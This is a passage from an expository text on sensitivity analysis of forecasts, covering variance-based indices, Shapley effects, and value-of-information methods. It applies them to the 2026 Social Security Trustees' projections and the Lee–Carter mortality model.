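|---|---|---|
| Variance of Y | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| First-order index of X₁ | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| First-order index of X₂ | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Interaction | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Average slope for X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Average slope for X₂ | 1 | 1 |

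The index of X₁ falls to 0.19 and the index of X₂ rises from 0.44 to 0.76, although the model responds to X₁ exactly as before and nothing about X₂ has changed. An input's index depends on both the model's sensitivity to that input and the input's spread. Because the index is a share of the total variance, it also depends on the spread of every other input.

Saltelli and colleagues list this dependence on the range and shape of the inputs among the desirable properties of a sensitivity measure. It is desirable for deciding what to study next. But a reader who sees only the 0.19 can't tell whether the model hardly responds to X₁ or the forecaster claims, perhaps wrongly, to know X₁ well.

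Publishing average slopes beside the indices helps the reader see whether an input's index is large because the input is uncertain or because the model is sensitive to it. A curved model's slope changes across the input range, so analysts sample slopes at many points, not just at the central values. In the method of Morris, which Jaxa-Rozen and Kwakkel describe, the analyst picks a random starting point, moves one input by a set step, divides the change in the output by the step, moves the next input from there, and repeats the whole path from other starting points. The mean of an input's slopes measures its overall influence. Analysts usually average the absolute values so that positive and negative slopes don't cancel. If the slopes vary a lot, the model is curved in that input or the input interacts with others, though the method does not show which.

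The standard version first rescales every input to run from 0 to 1, so the slope again depends on the input's spread, and doubling an input's range doubles its slope. To remove this dependence, the analyst has to divide the slope by the width of the range and report the result in natural units, such as millions per thousand pensioners.

When the model is a straight line in an input, multiplying the average squared slope for that input by the input's variance gives its total-effect variance. In the product, the slope for X₁ is X₂, and the average of its square is 1.25. Multiplying by the variance of X₁ gives 1.25 × 0.25 = 0.3125, the total-effect variance from before. But slope and spread aren't fully separate when inputs interact, because the slope for one input depends on the values of the others. For example, narrowing X₁ lowers the average squared slope for X₂ from 1.25 to 1.06.

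Another way to separate the two is to run the analysis again with one input's distribution replaced. Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, list this as a separate kind of study, which tests how far a result depends on the assumed distributions. The right-hand column of the table shows from such a rerun that halving the standard deviation of X₁ around the same mean would remove 42 per cent of the variance. Two forecasters who disagree about an index can swap distributions in the same way, and if the disagreement disappears, it was about the input.

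A rerun can also show what a policy would achieve. If a council fixes X₁ at 1 by rule, the variance of Y falls by 56 per cent. Learning the value of X₁ lowers the variance by only 44 per cent on average, because X₁ may turn out to be large, which would magnify any error in X₂.

### Varying one input at a time

The most popular method moves one input at a time away from its central value, so it doesn't account for inputs that interact or move together. *Good practice in sensitivity analysis for metrology* (Venton and Wright, 2024), a guide from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, cites a review of highly cited papers, 34 per cent of which used this method.

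For the product, moving one input at a time up and down by one standard deviation takes four runs. The outputs are 1.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 0.5, so Y appears to range from 0.5 to 1.5, with no sign of an interaction. The analyst could instead have used the four runs to move both inputs together, setting both high, both low, or one high and the other low. Those outputs are 2.25, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.75. Their variance is 0.5625, exactly the variance of Y, and the analyst can also calculate the shares of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.11 from them.

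Venton and Wright call a set of runs at all the corners a full factorial design. It needs 2ᵏ runs for k inputs, so ten inputs need 1,024 runs, compared with 20 for the one-at-a-time method. Random sampling is the alternative when there are too many corners to run.

In *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, Andrea Saltelli and Paola Annoni prove geometrically that the method is inefficient. All possible combinations of three inputs can be pictured as a cube with sides of length 1. An analyst who starts at the centre and moves one input at a time by up to half a unit can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, so every run lies inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. That ball fills about half of the cube, but with ten inputs its equivalent fills only 0.25 per cent of the corresponding shape, hence the earlier figure of more than 99.75 per cent unexplored. The runs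 cover even less than the ball, since they lie on a thin cross within it.

In an additive model, changing one input has the same effect whatever the values of the others, so leaving the corners of the input space unexplored does no harm. But one-at-a-time runs can't show whether a model is additive.

Saltelli and colleagues give several reasons why modellers still vary one input at a time. The results are easy to explain, because any change in the output must come from the input that moved. Modellers also trust their central values and dislike straying far from them, and a model is more likely to crash when many inputs move at once. A one-at-a-time table is useful for showing roughly how sensitive the output is to each input near the central forecast, and official bodies such as the US Social Security trustees publish such tables.

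### Correlated inputs

So far we have assumed that inputs are independent. Suppose instead that a programme's cost is the sum of wages and rent, with standard deviations of 1 million and 2 million, respectively. Suppose also that the two have a correlation of 0.5 because inflation raises both. The variance of the cost is then 1 + 4 + 2 = 7, where the last 2 comes from the covariance.

An analyst who learns the wage bill also learns something about the rent. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) gives formulas for the variance explained at each step. Learning wages first explains 4 of the 7 units of variance, which leaves 3 for rent. Learning rent first explains 6.25, which leaves 0.75 for wages. The share attributed to wages is therefore 57 per cent or 11 per cent, depending on the order, and nothing in the model or the data gives a reason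 to prefer either order.

When inputs are correlated, the terms in the decomposition of f are correlated too, so their variances no longer add up to the total, and the analyst has to decide how to divide the remaining covariance among the inputs. *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2022) notes that the decomposition is no longer unique, and that the indices can still be computed but do not clearly identify where the variability comes from. In the example, the first-order indices are 0.57 and 0.89, which add up to 1.46. The total-effect indices are 0.11 and 0.43, lower than the first-order ones, so the difference between the two no longer measures interaction.

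The column-swapping algorithm also fails. Taking one column from another matrix would pair a high-inflation wage bill with a low-inflation rent, which may be a very unlikely combination. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, discuss inputs for which some combinations cannot occur, for example because one must never exceed the other. They also examine an extension of the decomposition to dependent inputs, and find that it does not cover even correlated, normally distributed inputs. It can also give an input a negative share, which would rank that input below one that the model does not use.

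Owen and Prieur recommend a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Applied to variance, the rule averages how much each input adds to the explained variance over every possible order of adding the inputs. Wages add 4 if they come first and 0.75 if they come last, an average of 2.375, or 34 per cent of the total. Rent gets the other 66 per cent. These shares, called *Shapley effects*, are never negative. Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total; members who contribute equally get equal shares; a member who adds nothing to any group gets nothing; and when two games are added together, so are the shares. For independent inputs, the rule divides each interaction equally among the inputs involved, so in the product example X₁ and X₂ get half each.

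The averaging takes a lot of computation because it requires the explained variance of every possible group of inputs. Analysts can sample some of the orders, and they can replace a slow model with a fast statistical approximation. Iooss and Prieur tried such an approximation on a standard test function with three inputs. It gave accurate shares when fitted to 200 runs, but precision fell quickly with 100 or 50.

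The main objection is that an input can get a share without being in the model. If Y = X₁, and X₂ has a correlation of ρ with X₁, Iooss and Prieur show that X₂ receives ρ²/2 of the variance, which is about 40 per cent when ρ is 0.9. Some researchers call this "Shapley's joke". The condition that members who add nothing get nothing does not prevent it, because X₂ on its own helps to predict Y. A modeller looking for inputs to drop would keep X₂ unnecessarily. Herin and colleagues propose *proportional marginal effects*, which give unequal weight to the orders in which inputs are added, so that an input outside the model gets zero however strongly it is correlated with the others.

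Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, raise further objections to Shapley values in regression. If a model uses one input and the data contain nine perfect copies of it, that input gets only a tenth of the credit. They see no reason why importance should add up to a total when inputs interact, or why an input's share should depend on how it performs in small groups of inputs that would make poor models. They prefer to measure how much the predictions worsen when an input is left out, which is close to the total-effect index, but concede that this gives zero for an input with a perfect copy. In *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021), they grant that Shapley values can be useful for computer experiments, which is how a forecaster would use them.

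Owen and Prieur would reply that if two inputs always move together, the outcome is as much a function of one as of the other, so equal credit is reasonable. That works for predicting Y but not for changing it, since changing an input the model doesn't use has no effect on Y. For deciding what to measure, the first-order index is still the right guide even when inputs are correlated, because the council would learn something about rent from a study of wages.

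The forecaster can often avoid the dispute by adding the common cause to the model as an input. Suppose inflation accounts for half the variance of wages and half that of rent, which is enough to produce the correlation of 0.5. Once inflation is a separate input, the three sources are independent and the split is unique: 64 per cent for inflation, 29 per cent for the rest of the rent and 7 per cent for the rest of the wages.

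### When variance is the wrong target

Variance squares each outcome's distance from the mean, so a few extreme outcomes can dominate it. Suppose a city's yearly bill is either 10 or 20 million, with equal odds, depending on demand, and there is also a 1 per cent chance of a disaster costing 1,000 million. The disaster accounts for more than 99 per cent of the variance. An insurer would find that useful, but a treasurer planning for an ordinary year mainly needs to know about demand. In some forecasts the variance has no stable value, so shares of it are meaningless. This can happen when forecasting the date a quantity will reach a threshold, if its growth might be close to zero.

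Emanuele Borgonovo proposed a measure in 2007 that compares whole distributions. Iooss and Prieur describe it as the area between the outcome's probability curve and the same curve once one input is known. In symbols,

δᵢ = ½ E[ ∫ |p(y) − p(y | Xᵢ)| dy ]

where p(y) is the probability density of the outcome. If learning Xᵢ would leave the curve unchanged whatever its value, δᵢ is 0, and the measure can never exceed 1. For the city, where the outcomes are separate values and a sum replaces the integral, δ is 0.5 for demand and 0.02 for the disaster. That reverses the ranking by variance, because knowing the level of demand changes the odds of almost every outcome, while knowing that there will be no disaster barely changes them.

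The measure does not require the inputs to be independent, and it does not change if the analyst reports the outcome in logarithms. Its drawbacks are that the values for different inputs do not add up to 1, and that estimating a whole curve takes more care than estimating a variance.

If the forecast serves a decision, the analyst can measure what an input is worth in money. The *expected value of perfect information* on one input is the average gain from learning it before choosing:

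E[ best expected benefit once Xᵢ is known ] − best expected benefit now

Suppose a council is considering a bus depot with an expected net benefit of 5 million. Fuel prices could add or subtract 4 million and passenger numbers could add or subtract 6 million, with all four combinations equally likely. Fuel prices account for 31 per cent of the variance, but learning fuel prices alone is worth nothing because the expected benefit would become 1 or 9 million and the council would build either way. Learning passenger numbers would change the expected benefit to 11 million or to a loss of 1 million. The council would cancel if it expected a loss, saving 1 million, so the information is worth half a million on average. A survey that costs more than that is not worth commissioning.

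The first-order index is a special case of this calculation. If the decision is to publish a single number, and the penalty is the square of the error, the value of learning Xᵢ is exactly the variance that Xᵢ explains. With most other decisions, the value of learning an input differs from the variance it explains, and the values of learning inputs separately need not add up to the value of learning them together. Learning both fuel prices and passenger numbers would let the council avoid the one combination that loses 5 million, which is worth 1.25 million on average. Learning fuel prices alone is worth nothing, but it adds 0.75 million once the council knows how many passengers to expect.

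## Social Security projections: sensitivity tables and simulations

Social Security, the US public pension programme, is a good test case for this arithmetic because its Trustees publish both the range of each input and the slope. The programme pays benefits to retired and disabled workers and their families, funded mostly by a 12.4 per cent payroll tax. Every year the Trustees report to Congress on whether the money will last for the next 75 years. Their main measure is the *actuarial balance*, which is income minus cost over a valuation period, as a percentage of taxable payroll (the earnings on which people owe the tax). For 2026 to 2100 they put income, including existing reserves, at 13.68 per cent of payroll and cost at 18.10 per cent, so the balance is −4.42 per cent. Trust fund reserves cover the shortfall for now, but the Trustees expect them to run out in 2034.

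The Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026), which covers Old-Age, Survivors, and Disability Insurance, describes the uncertainty of its projections with scenarios, sensitivity tables and simulations. Of the three scenarios, the intermediate one contains the Trustees' best estimates. The low-cost scenario sets all the main assumptions to values that help the programme's finances, such as more births and faster wage growth, and the high-cost scenario sets them all to values that hurt. The balance is −0.64 in the low-cost scenario and −9.42 in the high-cost one. The Trustees attach no probability to either figure, and say only that actual cost is unlikely to be as extreme.

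The sensitivity tables in Appendix D use the same low-cost and high-cost values but change one assumption at a time. Appendix E reports 5,000 simulations in which all the main inputs vary randomly, so its ranges do have stated probabilities.

### One assumption at a time

The Social Security Administration gives each of nine assumptions its own table in Appendix D. The figures below come from those tables, except those in the last column, which are half the difference between the two balances.

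| Assumption | High-cost, central and low-cost values | Slope of the 75-year balance | Balance, high-cost to low-cost | Half-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children per woman | 1.40, 1.75, 2.10 | +0.22 per 0.1 child | −5.23 to −3.67 | 0.78 |
| Yearly fall in death rates (%) | 1.24, 0.73, 0.27 | −0.15 per 0.1 point | −5.20 to −3.76 | 0.72 |
| Net immigration (thousands a year) | 750, 1,176, 1,621 | +0.10 per 100 thousand | −4.86 to −4.00 | 0.43 |
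| Real wage growth (%) | 0.53, 1.14, 1.74 | +0.19 per 0.1 point | −5.61 to −3.27 | 1.17 |
| Inflation (%) | 1.80, 2.40, 3.00 | +0.02 per 0.1 point | −4.57 to −4.28 | 0.15 |
| Real interest rate (%) | 1.8, 2.3, 2.8 | +0.05 per 0.1 point | −4.68 to −4.18 | 0.25 |
| Share of covered earnings subject to the tax (%) | 81.0, 82.5, 84.0 | +0.13 per point | −4.62 to −4.24 | 0.19 |
| New disability awards per thousand insured workers | 5.5, 4.6, 3.7 | −0.04 per 0.1 award | −4.75 to −4.08 | 0.34 |
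| Recoveries per thousand disabled beneficiaries (their death rates vary too) | 8.9, 11.1, 13.3 | not given | −4.46 to −4.34 | 0.06 |

The ranges for wage growth and inflation are almost equally wide, at 1.21 and 1.20 percentage points, yet wage growth moves the balance by 2.34 points and inflation by only 0.29. The difference comes from the balance's sensitivity to each input. Faster real wage growth raises taxable payroll at once but raises benefits only gradually, as new people retire, because the yearly increases for existing pensioners follow prices, not wages. Higher inflation also raises payroll at once, but benefits catch up about a year later, so the programme gains only from the delay.

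### The fertility revision

The *total fertility rate* is the number of children an average woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years with the current birth rate at each age. In 2026 the Trustees changed their assumptions about this rate, but the sensitivity of the balance to it stayed the same, so the change in the balance can be traced to the input.

The Social Security Administration's *2025 OASDI Trustees Report* used long-run birth rates from 1.6 to 2.1 children per woman, which gave 75-year balances from −4.49 to −3.40, a width of 1.09 points. A year later the Trustees lowered the bottom of the birth-rate range to 1.40 and kept the top at 2.10. The balance now ranges from −5.23 to −3.67, a width of 1.56 points. In both reports the balance changes by 0.22 points per 0.1 child, and multiplying that slope by each birth-rate range predicts widths of 1.10 and 1.54. The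 balance range widened because the Trustees now think a wider range of birth rates is possible, not because the programme's finances became more sensitive to births.

They also lowered the central rate from 1.90 to 1.75. At 0.22 points per 0.1 child, this cut of 0.15 children should lower the balance by 0.33 points. The actuaries' figure for this change in the Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Demographic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026) is also 0.33. They attribute another 0.02 to new birth data and the altered path to the long-run rate, for a total of 0.35. The agreement confirms that the slope summarises the actuaries' model well, but it is not evidence that the model is right, since both figures come from it.

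According to the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Actuarial Status* (2026), the balance fell by 0.60 points, from −3.82 to −4.42. Fertility lowered it by 0.35, immigration updates by 0.21 and a new tax law by 0.16, while better prospects for near-term earnings and productivity raised it by 0.10. The remaining changes nearly cancelled out.

The same calculation fails for immigration. Central net immigration fell by 77 thousand people a year between the two reports, and at 0.10 points per 100 thousand this should have worsened the projection by 0.08 points, well short of 0.21. The Trustees had also reduced the number of unlawful entrants in the next few years and raised the number of departures, but the published figure for net immigration is an average over the last 65 years of the projection, so it reflects neither change. An input to a 75-year projection is a series of 75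 annual values, and a slope for its long-run level can't account for a change near the start.

The Trustees used judgement to choose the ends of the fertility range, after looking at the American record and at 18 other countries, where the latest rates run from 0.7 in Korea to 2.0 in India. They concluded that cultural and economic conditions make it highly unlikely that the American rate would stay below 1.40 for long, but they did not give a probability.

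### Combining the nine ranges

The nine half-ranges in the table add up to about 4.1 points, which is roughly how far the balance would move if every assumption went wrong in the same direction. If the assumptions are independent, the first-order rule is to take the square root of the sum of the squared half-ranges, which gives 1.7 points. Real wage growth accounts for about 47 per cent of the sum of squares, fertility for 21 per cent, death rates for 18 per cent and the other six for the remaining 14.

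The Trustees publish neither total, and the 1.7 needs careful handling because their ranges carry no stated probability. If each range were a 95 per cent range, 1.7 would be roughly the half-width of a 95 per cent range for the balance, and if each were an 80 per cent range, it would be the half-width of an 80 per cent range. The simulations in Appendix E give some idea of which is closer:

| Source | Range of the 75-year balance | Half-width |
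|---|---|---|
| Low-cost and high-cost scenarios | −9.42 to −0.64 | 4.4 |
| Straight sum of the nine half-ranges | | 4.1 |
| Simulations, 95 per cent range | −7.87 to −1.86 | 3.0 |
| Simulations, 80 per cent range | −6.47 to −2.75 | 1.9 |
| Square root of the sum of squares | | 1.7 |

So 1.7 is much closer to the simulated 80 per cent range than to the 95 per cent range. This is partly luck, because the simulations use different spreads for the inputs. But a reader who treated the sensitivity tables as 95 per cent ranges and combined them correctly would get a little over half the spread in the Trustees' simulations.

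The separate changes also do not add up to the scenario results. Taken one at a time, the nine unfavourable changes lower the balance by a total of 4.20 points, but the high-cost scenario, which makes them all at once, lowers it by 5.00. The nine favourable changes raise it by a total of 3.96 points, but the low-cost scenario raises it by only 3.78. Some of the gap may come from assumptions that have no table of their own, such as unemployment, but most of it is probably interaction between inputs, which tables that vary one input at a time cannot show. For example, longer lives increase the number of pensioners, which raises cost as a percentage of payroll more when low fertility has already shrunk the workforce.

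### The ranking depends on the outcome

An input has a separate sensitivity for each outcome, and the Trustees publish several outcomes. The next table gives the difference between the low-cost and high-cost results for three of them. The annual balance in the last column is income minus cost in 2100 alone.

| Assumption | 25-year balance | 75-year balance | Annual balance in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
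| Real wage growth | 1.45 | 2.34 | 4.39 |
| New disability awards | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Net immigration | 0.44 | 0.86 | 1.92 |
| Share of earnings taxed | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Death rates | 0.35 | 1.44 | 3.33 |
| Inflation | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Real interest rate | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Disability terminations | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Fertility | 0.04 | 1.56 | 6.29 |

Fertility ranks last in its effect on the 25-year balance, second for the 75-year balance and first for the year 2100. Children born in the 2030s will pay hardly any payroll tax before 2050. Until then, higher fertility costs the programme a little because some mothers work less and more children qualify for benefits. The 25-year balance is therefore slightly worse with 2.10 children per woman than with 1.40. By 2100, those children and their own children make up most of the workforce.

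A single slope also fits the distant outcome less well. Lowering fertility from 1.75 to 1.40 cuts the annual balance in 2100 by 3.61 points, while raising it by the same amount, to 2.10, adds 2.68 points. For the 75-year balance, the two effects are 0.81 and 0.75 points, so the relationship is nearly linear.

The interest rate affects the 75-year balance because a higher rate gives less weight to the distant years, when the deficits are largest. It does not affect the annual balance in 2100, which is calculated without interest.

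Changing any single assumption barely moves the year in which the trust funds run out. That year is 2034 in every table of Appendix D, except that fast wage growth delays it to 2035. The funds held $2.6 trillion at the end of the 2025 fiscal year, and under the intermediate assumptions they lose $188 billion in 2026 and $357 billion in 2033. With so little time left, most inputs cannot move far enough from their central paths to change the date. Changing all of them together has more effect, and the funds run out in 2032 in the high-cost scenario and 2048 in the low-cost one. The actuaries say that the fertility revision, which lowered the 75-year balance more than any other change, has very little effect on the depletion date.

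A statement that Social Security's future "depends on the birth rate" is therefore true of 2100 and false of 2034.

### How the simulations work

*A Stochastic Model of the Long-Range Financial Status of the OASDI Program* (Bye, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes the version of the simulations that the Trustees used in their 2023 report. The model has 55 random inputs, 42 of which are rates of mortality improvement for different ages and sexes. The others cover fertility, immigration and emigration, unemployment, inflation, interest rates, wages, and disability awards and recoveries. In each simulation, a computer draws a path for every input up to 2097, then calculates the resulting population, workforce, wages and benefits year by year, and the balance at the end.

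One of the simplest equations is for immigrants who arrive without permanent residence, including students, temporary workers and people who enter unlawfully:

O(t) = M + 0.66 × [O(t−1) − M] + shock

Here O(t) is the number of arrivals in year t, M is the long-run mean of 1.35 million, and the shock is a random draw. If arrivals are 100 thousand above the mean one year, they will on average be 66 thousand above it the next year and 44 thousand above it the year after. The actuaries estimated the coefficient of 0.66 and the usual size of the shocks from data for 1999 to 2020.

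The fertility equation has the same form but uses values from the previous four years, and the actuaries fitted it to data from 1917 onwards. Its four coefficients add up to 0.97, so a departure from the mean can last for decades, as the baby boom did. Unemployment, inflation and interest rates share a system of equations in which each depends on the previous two years' values of all three.

The actuaries set M to the Trustees' intermediate assumption rather than the historical average, and use historical data only for the variation around it. The median balance in the 2026 simulations, −4.38, is therefore close to the intermediate estimate of −4.42. Because this agreement follows from the design, it is not evidence that −4.42 is a good estimate.

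### Random long-run means

Until 2021, every simulation used the same long-run means. The simulated ranges therefore left out uncertainty about those means, which can matter more than the yearly shocks at long horizons.

In the 2021 report the actuaries began to draw a separate mean for each simulation:

mean in year t = Trustees' value + w(t) × d

The number d is a random error that stays the same throughout each simulation. The actuaries base its spread on the statistical error in estimating the mean from past data. The weight w(t) rises from 0.1 in the first year to 1 in the tenth, so that no input jumps away from its recent level.

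For immigrants without permanent residence, adding random means widened the 95 per cent range for a single year, 2097, only slightly, from 1.22 million to 1.37 million people. But the range for the average of the last 50 years about doubled, from 369 thousand to 748 thousand. The balance behaves more like the average because it depends on the whole period. In the 2023 simulations, its 95 per cent range was −6.39 to −1.68 without random means and −7.17 to −1.18 with them. The standard deviation rose from 1.20 to 1.51 points, which implies that uncertainty about the means (*parameter uncertainty*) accounts for roughly 37 per cent of the variance and yearly shocks (*process variance*) for the rest. With random means, only 5 of the 5,000 simulations ended with a positive balance.

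Bye and colleagues also ran the model with one group of inputs random and all the others fixed at their intermediate values:

| Random inputs | Standard deviation of the balance, fixed means | Standard deviation, random means |
|---|---|---|
| Fertility | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Mortality | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Economic inputs | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| New disability awards | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Immigration | 0.07 | 0.12 |
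| Disability recoveries | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| All inputs | 1.20 | 1.51 |

When the figures are squared, uncertainty about the mean accounts for 27 per cent of fertility's contribution but about 80 per cent of the contribution from disability awards. Record length may explain the difference, because in Farmer and Lafond's formula uncertainty about the mean matters more when the record is short relative to the forecast. The fertility record covers 105 years, longer than the 75-year forecast, while the disability record starts only in 1970.

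With random means, the variances of the separate groups add up to 94 per cent of the variance with everything random, so interactions between the groups are small. The balance is close to a sum of separate effects in the middle of its range. The high-cost scenario showed a stronger interaction because it sets every input to an extreme value.

### Similar slopes, different spreads

The inputs that matter most in the simulations are quite different from those that matter most in the sensitivity tables. The comparison below uses the 2023 report for both and shows each group's share of the sum of squares, calculated from the half-ranges in the sensitivity tables and from the standard deviations with random means in the simulations.

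| Inputs | Share from sensitivity tables | Share from simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Economic inputs | 55% | 33% |
| Mortality | 21% | 27% |
| Fertility | 13% | 31% |
| Immigration | 6% | 1% |
| New disability awards | 5% | 8% |

Either the two models respond differently to the same inputs, or the analysts gave them different input ranges. Bye and colleagues largely settled the question by running the simulation model on the Trustees' low-cost and high-cost values with all the randomness switched off. For fertility, the balance ranged from −4.34 to −3.13, almost the same as the −4.32 to −3.14 in the sensitivity table. The results for most other inputs matched nearly as well, except that the simulation model is about a third more sensitive to mortality.

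The disagreement about fertility is therefore about how uncertain the input is. Long-run fertility in the Trustees' 2023 scenarios ranged from 1.70 to 2.20 children per woman. In the simulations, the 95 per cent range for average fertility over the last 50 years was 1.32 to 2.67, nearly three times as wide. The ranges for real wage growth were almost the same, at 0.52 to 1.72 per cent in the scenarios and 0.46 to 1.80 per cent in the simulations.

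Multiplying the slope by the spread closely reproduces the simulated result for fertility. A 95 per cent range 1.35 children wide implies a standard deviation of about 0.34. At the 2023 slope of 2.4 points per child, this gives a standard deviation of about 0.82 points for the balance, which matches the simulations. Anyone who thinks the simulated fertility range is too wide can replace 0.34 with a smaller number and get a rough answer without running the model.

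A smaller number can be argued for. The Trustees do not expect fertility to return to the levels of the baby boom, when it peaked at 3.7 children per woman in 1957. But the variability in the fertility equation comes from a record that includes the boom, and the simulated range is roughly symmetrical, so including the boom makes both very high and very low fertility look more likely.

### Why the simulated ranges are usually narrower

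The simulations give a narrower range for the balance than the scenarios do, even though some of the simulations' inputs vary more. The Social Security Administration offers two main reasons for this.

In the high-cost scenario, every assumption is unfavourable at once. The simulations draw most inputs independently, so low fertility in one run may come with fast wage growth, which partly offsets it. If nine independent assumptions each had a one in ten chance of being as bad as their high-cost values, the chance of all nine being that bad together would be one in a billion.

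The balance also summarises 75 years. A scenario stays at its extreme throughout that period, but a simulation with very high costs in one year seldom has them in every year. In the 2026 report, the 95 per cent simulated range for the balance is therefore about a third narrower than the range across the scenarios. For annual cost in 2100, the two ranges are almost equally wide, at 13.79 to 32.43 per cent of payroll in the simulations and 12.99 to 32.51 per cent across the scenarios.

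The accumulated shortfall, measured against annual cost, is an exception. Its simulated range extends outside the range of the scenarios because the two methods treat interest rates differently. The high-cost scenario combines large deficits with a low real interest rate, which slows the growth of the shortfall. In the simulations, the interest rate is almost independent of costs, so some runs combine large deficits with high interest rates.

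A scenario that is extreme by one measure may be fairly moderate by another. In today's dollars, the shortfall is $50.7 trillion in the high-cost scenario, but the simulated 95 per cent range reaches $71.8 trillion. A likely reason is that the high-cost scenario assumes slow wage growth, so the shortfall is a larger percentage of a smaller payroll.

### Why the true range may be wider

The Trustees warn that the true range of uncertainty may be wider than the simulated one. The equations reflect only the years used to fit them, and the Trustees expect substantial shifts that those years do not fully capture. The results also depend on the form of the equations and on how closely the inputs move together. Retirement, marriage, divorce and labour force participation have no random variation of their own, and adding it would change the results.

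The random means cover only part of the uncertainty about the equations. The actuaries tried varying the other coefficients, such as the 0.66 in the immigration equation, but decided to keep them fixed. For some inputs, a high percentage of the draws had produced fluctuations that grew without limit, which contradicts the equations' assumptions. Each simulation's mean also stays constant after the ten-year phase-in, so a lasting shift in the middle of the century can only come from accumulated yearly shocks.

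Recent changes to the fertility assumption show how far the centre of the simulations can move. In 2023 the Trustees assumed 2.00 children per woman in their central projection and 1.70 in their high-cost projection. By 2026 they had lowered the central rate to 1.75, only slightly above the 2023 high-cost rate. At the current slope, that revision changes the 75-year balance by about 0.55 points. The actual rate was 1.60 in 2024, and the actuaries estimate 1.59 for 2025, so even the new central assumption requires fertility to rise.

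Other official forecasters don't expect fertility to rise. The Congressional Budget Office assumes the rate will fall to 1.53 by 2035 and stay near that level, and the Census Bureau projects 1.55 in 2100. Applying the Trustees' slope to a rate of 1.53 lowers the 75-year balance from −4.42 to about −4.9. That is well inside the simulated 80 per cent range, but if those forecasters are right, the range should be centred about half a point lower.

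## Mortality trends and insurers' capital

The Social Security simulations draw 42 rates of mortality improvement for different ages and sexes. In 1992 Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter published a simpler model, in which one number per year moves the death rates at every age. *Understanding the Lee-Carter Mortality Forecasting Method* (Girosi and King, 2007) reports that it became the dominant method of forecasting mortality. Insurers care about such forecasts because a company that has promised incomes for life loses money if its customers live longer than it expected.

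### The Lee–Carter model

Apart from a small error term, the model is

ln m(x,t) = a(x) + b(x)k(t)

Here m(x,t) is the death rate at age x in year t, and a(x) is the average of its logarithm over the years of data. The index k(t) is the general level of mortality in year t, and the slope b(x) is how strongly the death rate at age x responds to the index. If b(x) is 0.05 and k(t) falls by 2, the death rate at that age falls by about 10 per cent.

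Forecasters cannot observe k directly, so they estimate it from death rates. They average the log death rates at each age to get a(x), subtract it, and then use a matrix method (singular value decomposition) to find the values of b and k whose products best reproduce the remainder. D'Amato, Piscopo and Russolillo (2011) found in *The mortality of the Italian population* that this single index explained 91.6 per cent of the variation in Italian death rates from 1950 to 2006 for men and 95.7 per cent for women.

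To forecast, Lee and Carter treated k as a *random walk with drift*:

k(t) = k(t−1) + d + shock

The drift d is the average yearly change, and each shock permanently shifts the level from which the next year starts. For the United States, d is −0.365 and the shocks have a standard deviation of 0.652, according to *The Lee-Carter Model* (2017), university course notes that reproduce the original forecast.

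### Three sources of spread in life expectancy

The forecast in the course notes starts from 1989 and puts life expectancy in 2050 at 84.3 years. Over those 61 years, the yearly shocks accumulate to a standard deviation of 0.652 × √61, or 5.1 units of k. The resulting 95 per cent range for life expectancy is 80.7 to 87.7 years, so a one-unit change in k changes life expectancy by about a third of a year.

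This range assumes that the forecaster knows the drift exactly. *Mortality in a heterogeneous population* (2018) shows that the standard error of a drift estimated from n years of data is about σ/√(n−1). Lee and Carter had about 90 years of the index, so the standard error of their drift was about 0.07 a year, which adds up to 4.2 units of k by 2050. Combining 5.1 and 4.2 as independent errors gives 6.6. The range for life expectancy widens by 30 per cent, to roughly 80 to 89 years, and uncertainty in the drift accounts for about 41 per cent of the variance.

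Uncertainty in the drift adds more to the forecast error when the record is shorter. *Mortality Modelling and Forecasting*, a review of these methods, reports that including it raised the standard error of k by less than 2 per cent for a one-year forecast, but by 25 to 63 per cent for a 51-year forecast. The formula gives 25 per cent for a record of about 90 years and 63 per cent for a record of about 30 years.

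The review also says that Lee and Carter left out drift error. That seems true of their year-by-year forecasts, since the course notes closely reproduce the 2050 range from shocks alone. But their headline forecast for 2065, a life expectancy of 86.05 years (plus 3.9 or minus 5.6), includes uncertainty about the trend.

Even the wider range depends on the drift being constant. The usual estimate of d is the last value of k minus the first, divided by the number of years between them, so an epidemic in the first or last year can distort the whole forecast. Liu and Yu (2011), in *Assessing and extending the Lee-Carter model for long-term mortality prediction*, suggest using the median yearly change instead. They also found evidence that the trend in male mortality changed during the twentieth century. If so, a longer record can give a precise estimate of a drift that no longer applies.

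Lee and Carter did not include errors in the estimated age pattern, a(x) and b(x), because uncertainty about the future path of k usually dominates in the long term, according to *Mortality Modelling and Forecasting*.

That reasoning applies to statistical errors in the fitted pattern, but the model also assumes that the pattern stays fixed. Suppose the death rate at age 70 is one and a half times the rate at 65, and that it falls by 1.5 per cent a year while the rate at 65 falls by 1 per cent. After 81 years the two rates are equal, and from then on the model forecasts a higher death rate at 65 than at 70. Girosi and King prove that the forecast age profile always becomes unrealistic eventually. This matters more to an insurer with customers in a narrow age band than to a forecaster of life expectancy at birth, because that measure averages over all ages.

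### Process, parameter and model risk

*A Two-Population Mortality Model to Assess Longevity Basis Risk* (2021) divides these sources into what actuaries call process, parameter and model error. In Lee–Carter, the yearly shocks are process error and the uncertain drift is parameter error. Model error is uncertainty about which model to select, including the possibility that the drift changes or that b(x) does not stay fixed.

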